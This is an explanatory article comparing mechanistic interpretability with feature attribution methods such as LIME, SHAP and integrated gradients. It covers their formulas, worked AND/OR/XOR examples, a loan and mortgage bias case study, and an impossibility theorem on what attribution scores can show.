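# Mechanistic interpretability compared with feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP

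## What are the two kinds of method, and on what dimensions do they differ?

Feature attribution and mechanistic interpretability are two approaches to explaining what a machine-learning model does. A feature attribution method gives each part of an input, such as a table column, a pixel or a word, a score for its contribution to the model's output. The best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from 2017. Both usually work without looking inside the model. They run it on many altered inputs and calculate the scores from the changes in its output. Mechanistic interpretability applies to neural networks. Researchers examine the inside of a trained network and try to identify the variables and steps that produce its behaviour.

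### One loan application, two explanations

Researchers have run both kinds of method on language models that judge credit applications. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) gave four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) a written list of a borrower's details and asked each for the probability of repayment. The researchers then computed SHAP scores from inputs and outputs alone. The software repeatedly swaps some of the borrower's details for stand-in values and queries the model again, using about 440 queries per application. The result is one signed number per detail. For example, a borrower's income might add four percentage points to the predicted probability, and a large existing debt might subtract seven.

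AlMarri and colleagues also asked the models which way each detail would push the prediction, and compared the answers with the direction of the SHAP scores. On the loan data, Gemma-2-9B, the best of the four, matched on 8 of 12 details. Qwen-2.5-7B matched on 4, the number expected from guessing at random among "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

The mechanistic counterpart is *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* by Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), a preliminary draft on mortgages. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications, each pair with the same credit score, income, loan size and other relevant details. The two applications differed only in the applicant's name, which suggested either a Black or a White American. Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer Google model, approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence. Tripathy and Buckmann then recorded the numbers inside the network at the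 point where it produces its answer, and calculated the average difference between the groups. That difference grew from layer to layer, up to the second-last. By adding a multiple of it back into the middle layers, they could reverse almost every decision when they moved applications with White-associated names towards the Black average, but far fewer when they moved applications the other way. In Qwen2.5, a model from another developer, the asymmetry was reversed.

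The experiment used multiples of 5 to 40 times the average difference, so it shows that the signal can drive the decision, but not whether it does so at its natural size. The equal approval rates suggest that it ordinarily does not. A SHAP analysis of the same model, with the name as an input, would give the two groups of names about the same average score. That result would describe the outputs correctly but would not show that the signal exists.

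### Weights and activations

A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. In a basic layer, each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, which then stay the same for every input. The result a is an activation, which exists only while the network processes a particular input. A different loan application produces different activations from the same weights.

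*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how transformers, including language models such as Gemma-3, process text. The model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings enter the residual stream, a running total that passes through all the layers. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its own result to it. Attention layers move information between token positions, so information about a subject can reach its verb. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token.

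Because the layers add to the stream without overwriting it, researchers can split the final total into contributions from separate parts and measure how much each part raised or lowered a given logit. To do this, they often reduce the output to one number. Tripathy and Buckmann allowed their model only the answers "A" (approve) and "B" (deny), and subtracted the logit of B from the logit of A. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024), which examines how the small model GPT-2 handles questions about fair-lending law, subtracts the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes".

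Anyone with the weights can compute every activation exactly, so getting the data is not the hard part of mechanistic work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a complete record of the arithmetic for one input is a formal proof that the network gives its output, but is neither short nor illuminating. Researchers want a description in fewer and more meaningful terms.

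### Four distinctions

Four pairs of terms recur in comparisons of the two families, and none of them coincides exactly with the line between them.

A method is post-hoc if researchers apply it to a model after training. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree, whose branches a loan officer can follow from "income above 40,000?" to "approve". SHAP on a language model is post-hoc, and so is the mortgage experiment, because researchers examined Gemma-3 after it was trained. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, list LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and mechanistic tools together as post-hoc. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead count mechanistic work as a third kind. They argue that post-hoc methods yield stories that happen to match a model's behaviour, whereas mechanistic researchers try to extract a structure already present in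 the trained network. Their argument is about what an explanation refers to. Both families are still post-hoc in the literal sense, so timing does not distinguish them.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one input, or inputs near it. Smart and Kasirzadeh give the example of telling an applicant that they would have been approved if their income were 5,000 dollars higher. A global explanation covers a whole stated range of inputs. One example is a curve of average predicted house price against floor area. Both kinds of method can be used at either scope, although writers commonly class attribution as local and mechanistic interpretability as global. AlMarri and colleagues pooled attribution scores from 250 cases per dataset to describe how a model treats a column in general, and a mechanistic researcher may spend weeks on a single prompt.

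Model-agnostic methods work on any model because they need only inputs and outputs. AlMarri and colleagues could therefore compare their language models' SHAP scores with those of LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and has no layers or attention. Model-specific methods depend on the parts of one type of model, or of a single model. The direction that Tripathy and Buckmann found in Gemma-3 is a list of numbers that has no meaning in Qwen2.5, so they had to repeat the analysis there.

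White-box access includes a model's weights and activations, while black-box access is limited to its inputs and outputs. A customer who sends text to a commercial model over the internet usually has only black-box access, which is enough to run LIME or SHAP. Steering a model from its middle layers requires white-box access. This distinction is easy to confuse with the previous one, but integrated gradients illustrates the difference. This attribution method averages the output's sensitivity to each part of the input along a path from a reference input. Computing those sensitivities requires white-box access, yet the method works on any network with usable derivatives and, like SHAP, gives one score for each part of the input.

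### Two meanings of "feature"

In the literature on LIME and SHAP, a feature is a part of the input, such as the income column. In mechanistic interpretability, the word usually means something inside the network. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the basic units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. They concede that the notion remains elusive. The terms "input feature" and "internal feature" distinguish the two senses.

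An internal feature need not be a single neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. One leading hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activations across a layer, and its strength on a given input is how far the activations point in that direction. A feature may not match any concept that people have a word for.

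Race in lending shows why the two meanings of "feature" should be kept separate. In the mortgage prompts, the applicant's name is an input feature but race is not, so SHAP can score only the name. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports an even less direct case, in which the model's internal race signal peaks at the name of the applicant's university when it is Howard or BYU. An attribution method could give the university a high score, but an analyst would have to infer that it stands in for race. Conversely, the claim that "the race feature is active" describes the model's activations and does not establish whether the decision would change with another name.

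### Where the term came from

In the second half of the 2010s, machine learning research focused mostly on image classification, and researchers mostly explained classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels the output is most sensitive to. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to dissatisfaction with these maps. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term and first used it publicly in a series of articles that began in March 2020. The articles were about circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that carry out particular behaviours. Olah has since confirmed that he wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, about which scepticism was growing. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic gave the first explicit definition in 2021, comparing the work to turning a compiled program back into readable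 source code.

The term then spread to work that did not fit its original definition. When Olah's circle moved from images to language models, other researchers had been studying those models' internal representations since about 2016, often with similar tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of the term today. The narrow technical use covers only research that discovers causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations. Their example is the mechanism by which a model continues "ABABA" with "B". Some attention heads search for an earlier "A", others attend to the token after it, and together they produce the prediction. The broad technical use covers any study of weights or activations, including one that finds only correlations. The other two uses are cultural. One refers to work by people from a community with roots in AI safety, and the other to interpretability research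 as a whole.

The cultural uses produce some odd results. In his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda counts activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input, as mechanistic, but excludes the paper he credited with the technique. Only the technical uses help in a comparison with SHAP, and both exclude methods that never use activations.

### Two ways to draw the boundary

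Bereska and Gavves sort interpretability research into four paradigms. Behavioural methods are used to study the relation between inputs and outputs. Attributional methods use gradients, the derivatives of the output, to trace a prediction back to parts of the input. Concept-based methods search the activations for a high-level concept such as honesty, often by training a small classifier on them. Mechanistic methods build up from neurons, connections and internal features to the causal steps between input and output.

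Bereska and Gavves class LIME and Shapley-value methods as "behavioural" because they sort methods largely by how researchers obtain their evidence. Most practitioners, however, would name these methods first if asked for an attribution method, and sorting by the form of the result would put SHAP beside integrated gradients. The mortgage study is also hard to classify. Finding a direction for race and adding it back resembles what Bereska and Gavves call representation engineering, which they file under concept-based work, but it is also a causal intervention on the network's internals and so meets Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow definition.

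Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the two kinds of method by the type of explanation that researchers seek. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation concerns only the neural network, not the larger system of prompts, sampling rules and tools around it. Whether attribution scores meet this condition depends on what the analyst measures. AlMarri and colleagues explained a probability that the model wrote out as text in reply to a prompt template, so their scores describe the larger system. SHAP scores for the difference between two logits would meet the condition.

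An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that really exist, unlike a useful idealisation, which is a rule of thumb that helps people predict. The income column and the model's outputs are real, but the score is an average over hypothetical applications that combine some of the borrower's details with others from a background set. AlMarri and colleagues used five cluster centres as the background set, and these are composites rather than real borrowers. No quantity in the network corresponds to the score. The score is still a fact about the function that the network computes, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for the entities inside the model that produce its outputs, so the score does not meet their criterion.

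SHAP fails most clearly on the *causal-mechanistic* criterion, which requires a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. It does go beyond correlation, because the software changes the input and records the resulting output. But it leaves out every step between the changed income and the changed output, so two networks with quite different internal steps would receive identical scores if their outputs agreed on every input.

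Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not separately define *falsifiable*. In the ordinary sense, an explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation could show that it is wrong. A SHAP score is falsifiable as a calculation, because another analyst with the same model and background data can recompute it and find an error. As an explanation of why the model refused a particular loan, however, the score rules out very little until someone adds a claim about what the model would do on another input.

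SHAP does not meet the definition, since failing one requirement is enough to exclude a method. Mechanistic research often falls short of the requirement for a gapless chain too. Tripathy and Buckmann can reverse decisions by intervening inside the model, but they do not trace the whole path from the name to the answer, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate internal features, failed to isolate the race signal. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that requiring a complete path from input to output would exclude most early work in the field, including the "ABABA" result. The definition is better read as a description of the field's goal.

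Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate activations it implies closely match the real ones, layer by layer. Researchers can test a mechanism for explanatory faithfulness even if it covers only the middle of a network, by comparing the activations it implies with the real ones there. They cannot test a SHAP score this way, because it implies no intermediate activations.

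## How do LIME and SHAP compute an explanation?

LIME and SHAP both alter an input by switching parts of it off. They differ mainly in how much each altered input counts towards the result.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly near one input. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The procedure for explaining its output on one post has five steps:

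1. The software represents the post as a list of ones, one for each distinct word, and makes altered copies by changing a random selection of the ones to zeros. A zero means that the word is missing.
2. It turns each list back into text and queries the classifier for the probability of "Atheism".
3. It weights each copy by its similarity to the original post, so a copy that lacks two words counts for more than a copy that lacks fifty.
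4. It fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's probabilities from the ones and zeros, using at most K words.
5. It reports the coefficients. A coefficient of 0.2 for a word means that, in posts similar to this one, keeping the word raises the predicted probability by about 20 percentage points.

In symbols, the explanation ξ(x) of an input x is the model g that minimises a sum of two terms:

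ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the classifier and G is the set of candidate explanations, in this case linear models. Each z′ is a list of ones and zeros, and z is the text it stands for. The loss L adds up the squared errors of g over all the altered copies, each weighted by πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). This weight shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. The complexity penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses K words or fewer and infinite otherwise.

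Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K words with lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, because trying every set of K words would take too long. They then refit the coefficients of the chosen words by least squares. The running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network, took about ten minutes.

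The newsgroup classifier correctly labeled 94% of the posts it had not seen in training, but the explanation for one post gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

The analyst has to choose σ, K and the parts to switch off, and each choice limits what LIME can find. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no set of patches can represent that reason. The random sampling can also affect the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues say the weights make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats the fitting procedure itself as a source of uncertainty.

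### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of one form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

M is the number of input features, each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing, and φᵢ is its score. Lundberg and Lee then imposed three requirements. The scores and φ₀ must add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input must get zero (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score must not fall (consistency). Only one set of scores satisfies all three, the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players:

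φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all features, S is a subset that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all M! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. An equivalent procedure is to reveal a borrower's details to the model one at a time, note how much the prediction changes when income is added, and average that change over every possible order.

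Most models cannot accept an input with the income left blank, so the analyst has to decide what v(S) means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three common definitions:

- The marginal definition replaces the missing details with values from a background set, whatever the details that remain. It can create implausible borrowers, such as one with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage.
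- The conditional definition averages the model's output over borrowers who share the details that are present. The combinations are realistic, but the analyst must estimate how the details vary together. A column that the model ignores can also receive a score, because knowing a borrower's education, for example, changes the income one would expect.
- The single-reference definition replaces each missing detail with one fixed value, such as zero or the average.

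The conditional and marginal versions agree in general only if the input features are statistically independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version, but their practical methods assume independence and so calculate the marginal one. The uniqueness theorem does not determine which version to use, because it applies only after the analyst has chosen one.

The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a score. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the feature's value minus its background average. Suppose every extra 10,000 dollars of income adds two percentage points to the predicted probability of repayment. An applicant who earns 60,000 dollars gets +4 points for income if the background average is 40,000, and −2 points if it is 70,000.

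Exact calculation requires the output for all 2^M subsets. The 12 details in AlMarri and colleagues' loan data have 4,096 subsets, which comes to 20,480 queries with their five background cases. They used about 440. Such savings are possible because of KernelSHAP, in which Lundberg and Lee recover Shapley values from the same kind of weighted regression as LIME. They drop the complexity penalty and replace the proximity weights with

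π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of features present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, each subset of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and each subset of two gets 0.125. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input. LIME's weights favour copies close to the original, whereas these treat nearly empty and nearly full subsets alike. If the analyst samples only some subsets, the result is an estimate. *Shapley Values* (2025) confirms that it converges to the exact values as the sample grows.

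### Completeness and linearity

Local accuracy is one form of a property usually called completeness. The scores must add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over the baseline distribution:

φ₁ + … + φ_M = f(x) − E[f(X)]

If a model gives an applicant an 82% chance of repayment and the background average is 75%, the SHAP scores must add up to seven percentage points. LIME does not guarantee this, because its fitted model need not exactly match either the classifier's prediction for the applicant or the background average.

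Linearity concerns combinations of models. If a bank averages the predictions of two models, the scores for the combination should be the average of the scores for each:

φᵢ(a·f₁ + b·f₂) = a·φᵢ(f₁) + b·φᵢ(f₂)

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, state the property in this form. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use a narrower version, which requires a feature's score to depend only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature. They count both SHAP and integrated gradients as complete and linear, and prove that scores with these properties can still be misleading.

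### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest score for a neural network is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when input feature i changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every input feature. But the gradient describes the function's behavior only near the current input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

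Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the network receives blends of the baseline and the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks and an all-zero embedding for text, and they approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

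Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions even though both satisfy completeness. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

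Integrated gradients requires white-box access, but like SHAP, it gives identical scores to networks whose outputs agree on every input. Some Shapley methods also need white-box access, such as TokenShapley, which scores the words of a prompt by comparing activations in the model's final layer (*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, 2026).

### A worked example with AND, OR and XOR

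Three functions of two yes-or-no inputs are small enough to calculate by hand. AND outputs 1 if both inputs are 1. OR outputs 1 if at least one is. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one is. The input to explain is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). With two features there are two orderings, so the Shapley value of the first input is

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

- AND: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5
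- OR: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5
- XOR: ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = 0

The second input gets the same score by symmetry. AND and OR therefore receive identical explanations, although at (1, 0) AND outputs 0 and OR outputs 1. Both scores are zero for XOR, although changing either input on its own flips the output. All three results satisfy completeness because the scores sum to the change in output from baseline to input, which is 1 for AND and OR and 0 for XOR.

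A linear fit that weights all four corners equally gives the same slopes. The slope for the first input is the average output when that input is 1 minus the average output when it is 0. For AND this is (0 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5, for OR (1 + 1)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and for XOR (1 + 0)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0. The intercept is the average of all four outputs minus half of each slope. This gives 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 for AND, 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for OR, and 0.5 for XOR.

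| Function | Outputs at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Shapley values | Slopes of the equal-weight fit | Intercept | R² | Effect of removing one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25 | 2/3 | 1, 1 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 2/3 | 0, 0 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1, −1 |

R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the fit accounts for. The XOR fit predicts 0.5 at every corner and misses each by 0.5, so its R² is zero. An analyst who sees this knows that the zero slopes reflect a failed fit, not irrelevant inputs. The AND and OR fits miss every corner by 0.25, which shows that the inputs interact but not how. The intercepts of these two fits differ, but KernelSHAP's do not because it fixes the intercept at the baseline output, which is 0 for all three functions. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend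 estimating how well the fit matches the model on the sampled copies and showing the user that estimate.

LIME's proximity weights would change the result. With a very small σ, the corner (0, 0) has almost no weight, and the slopes approach the last column of the table, which gives the effect of removing one input from (1, 1). These effects are different for each of the three functions, but they are no longer complete. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) illustrates this with AND, where the two scores add up to 2 but the output rises by only 1.

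### Scoring the parts of a prompt

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so an analyst can treat it as a classifier with a very large number of classes. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the eight-token prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?" as an example. The most probable next token was "No", at about 36%. Shapley values can divide the log-probability of "No" among the eight prompt tokens. A six-token reply involves six such predictions, and therefore 48 scores.

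Researchers reduce that number by scoring larger units. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates Shapley values for whole retrieved documents. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends the approach to a model's written reasoning and scores earlier steps for their effect on later ones.

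Removing larger units also distorts the input less. Deleting the token "5" from "Age: 50" leaves "Age: 0", and the model's output then reflects a nonsensical age. *TabSHAP* (2026) avoids this by removing the whole field at once. Another option is to replace a place name with a different one, which keeps the sentence plausible but measures the effect of naming another place rather than naming none. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) removes a token by letting its position take any value in the vocabulary.

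The analyst must also reduce the reply to one number, and the choice of number determines what the scores explain. *ContextCite* (2024) uses the probability of a particular statement in the reply. Naudot and colleagues compare the meaning of each new reply with that of the original, which works even if the provider of a closed model withholds probabilities. *TabSHAP* measures how close the predicted class probabilities stay to those for the full prompt, so a positive score doesn't always mean that a field favoured the predicted class. A field that made the model less certain can also bring the prediction closer to the original.

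Sampling replies at random can also prevent Shapley scores from adding up to the total, a property called completeness. The outputs for intermediate subsets cancel in the sum only if each subset has the same output every time it comes up, and drawing a new reply each time can change that output. Naudot and colleagues restore completeness by storing the first reply for each subset and reusing it. However, another run could store different replies and produce different scores.

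Computing time still depends mainly on the number of subsets. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) measures the influence of 15 examples placed in a prompt. Because 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets per case were too many, the researchers sampled 20 random orderings, which took 301 runs of the model. Rankings of the examples from two halves of the orderings had a correlation of only 0.73, so a considerable part of each ranking was noise. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) measures how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect the accuracy of five language models on exam questions. The adjectives have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, and Malmqvist sampled 200 per question. The average scores were small and depended on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-4o-mini, "academic" scored −0.006 when the instruction came before the question and +0.009 when it came after.

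Several recent methods get better estimates from the same number of queries. *PolySHAP* (2026) recommends drawing subsets of every size equally often and adds products of input features to the KernelSHAP regression. A product term solves the XOR problem, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ reproduces XOR exactly. The number of possible products grows quickly, and according to *ProxySPEX* (2025) an earlier framework for scoring interactions could not handle more than about 20 features. *SPEX* (2025) raised the limit to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. The choice of estimator makes a large difference even on small problems. When *ShapleyOG* (2026) compared estimators on film reviews divided into 14 parts, with a budget of 4,096 queries (a quarter of all subsets), the worst estimator's error was more than 70 times the best one's.

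Leave-one-out attribution needs fewer queries because it removes each part of the prompt only once. It takes one query per part, plus one for the full prompt. For long prompts, even this requires a lot of computation. One method in *AttriBoT* (2024) runs the removals on a smaller model, at some loss of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, instead fade tokens out gradually and use gradients to estimate the effect of removing each one completely. If the output responds smoothly enough to the fading, the number of model evaluations depends on the desired accuracy and not on the length of the prompt. The method requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model.

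Leave-one-out also gives no credit to redundant information, just as it gives none to the inputs of OR when both are true. If two retrieved passages both contain the answer, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so both score zero. Methods that remove random groups of passages, such as ContextCite, can detect that the output depends on them because some of the groups include both.

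## What can be concluded from an attribution score?

People who consult attribution scores often want to know what the model would do with a different input. A refused loan applicant asks whether a higher income would help, which is a question of recourse. A hospital asks whether a diagnosis depends on the watermark on an X-ray, a spurious feature that the model ought to ignore. People usually take a positive score to mean that the output rises with the feature, and a score near zero to mean that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival result. The XOR example has already shown that a feature can matter even when its score is near zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that both interpretations can fail for every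 complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, once the models are flexible enough.

### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Suppose an applicant earns 60,000 dollars and wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the predicted probability of repayment. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a choice between two hypotheses about the model:

- H₀: near 60,000 dollars, the output rises with income.
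- H₁: near 60,000 dollars, the output falls with income.

The user sees only the scores φ and applies some rule h, where h(φ) is the probability of rejecting H₀. The rule can be as simple as "reject if the score for income is negative". It can also combine all the scores or include a coin flip. Two numbers measure how good it is:

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ) among all models for which H₀ is true

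sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ) among all models for which H₁ is true

A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. A coin flip has 0.5 for both, and a rule that always rejects H₀ has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The two numbers add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the scores.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. If the question concerns incomes between 55,000 and 65,000 dollars, one borrower in the background data who earns 40,000 is enough to meet the baseline condition. Second, for any behaviour inside that range, the class of possible models contains models that behave that way there and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition because they can represent any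 function made of straight-line pieces.

Under these assumptions, every complete and linear attribution method and every rule h satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule based on the scores can therefore guarantee a better result than guessing.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof works by changing the model far from the input, which can produce any score whatever the model does near the input. Three invented models with income as their only input feature illustrate this. The baseline is a single reference borrower who earns 40,000 dollars, and each model's output follows straight lines between the points in the table.

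| Model | Output at 40,000 (baseline) | At 55,000 | At 60,000 (applicant) | At 65,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | +10 points |
| B | 70% | 85% | 80% | 75% | +10 points |
| C | 90% | 75% | 80% | 85% | −10 points |

Completeness requires the score to equal the model's output for the applicant minus its output at the baseline. Models A and B therefore get the same score, even though a raise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. Models A and C get opposite scores, even though they give the applicant the same output at any income between 55,000 and 65,000 dollars.

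The argument also holds for models that add up a separate function of each input feature, because linearity lets us apply the one-feature calculation to income alone. The inequality holds because A and B have the same score φ, so the rule rejects H₀ with the same probability h(φ) for both. H₀ is true of A, so the specificity is at most 1 − h(φ). H₁ is true of B, so the sensitivity is at most h(φ), and the two add up to at most 1.

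Any method that condenses a model into a few numbers will give some different models the same numbers. The theorem establishes the stronger result that, for every question and every score, infinitely many pairs of models share that score but differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about.

### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not cover linear models because they violate its second assumption. If the features are independent, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its background average gives the feature's weight, which determines how the model's output changes when the feature is raised or lowered.

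The impossibility theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a small enough change in a feature, the gradient separates models that respond from models that don't, with specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1. The gradient fails for larger changes, but SHAP and integrated gradients fail even for small ones, because their scores still depend on the model's output at a distant baseline.

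The proof uses the marginal definition of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional definition but leave the proof to future work. They also say the argument would carry over to discrete features with more than a few values. It would not cover prompts in which each word is either present or absent, although AND and OR show that scores for these prompts can be ambiguous too.

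Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over a very simple class of models, because specificity and sensitivity are worst cases and training may rarely produce models like B. The class is f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input is x = 1, and the nth powers of the baseline values have an average between ½ and 1. Any complete and linear score then has the opposite sign to the slope for at least a quarter of the models, but fewer than half. For example, f(x) = x² − x has a positive slope at 1, but if the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

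With n = 2 and a baseline that averages zero, the sign of the score is wrong for 29% to 31% of the models in this class. That is little or no better than ignoring the scores and always answering "the output falls", which would be wrong for 31% because the slope is negative for most of these models.

### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested whether the awkward cases still occur when networks are trained in the ordinary way on real data. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained each network's outputs on 20 test examples.

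To find the correct answers, the researchers made 20 copies of each example, shifting one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and keeping the others fixed. In the recourse task, the correct answer was "increase" if the model's average output was higher for the upward shifts than for the downward ones. In the spurious-feature task, the model counted as sensitive to a feature if its output varied more over the copies than in 80% of comparison cases. The researchers then interpreted the attribution scores, taking a score above a threshold as "increase" in the first task and a score whose absolute value exceeded a threshold as "sensitive" in the second. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted the trade-off between true and false positives.

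SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Three simpler local methods did much better on some of the tabular data: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and a version of LIME that samples numerical values near the input. These three methods also failed on other tabular tasks, and every method was close to guessing on images. Shifts of 1% to 50% of the range gave similar results. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they provide little evidence about scores for whole patches of an image.

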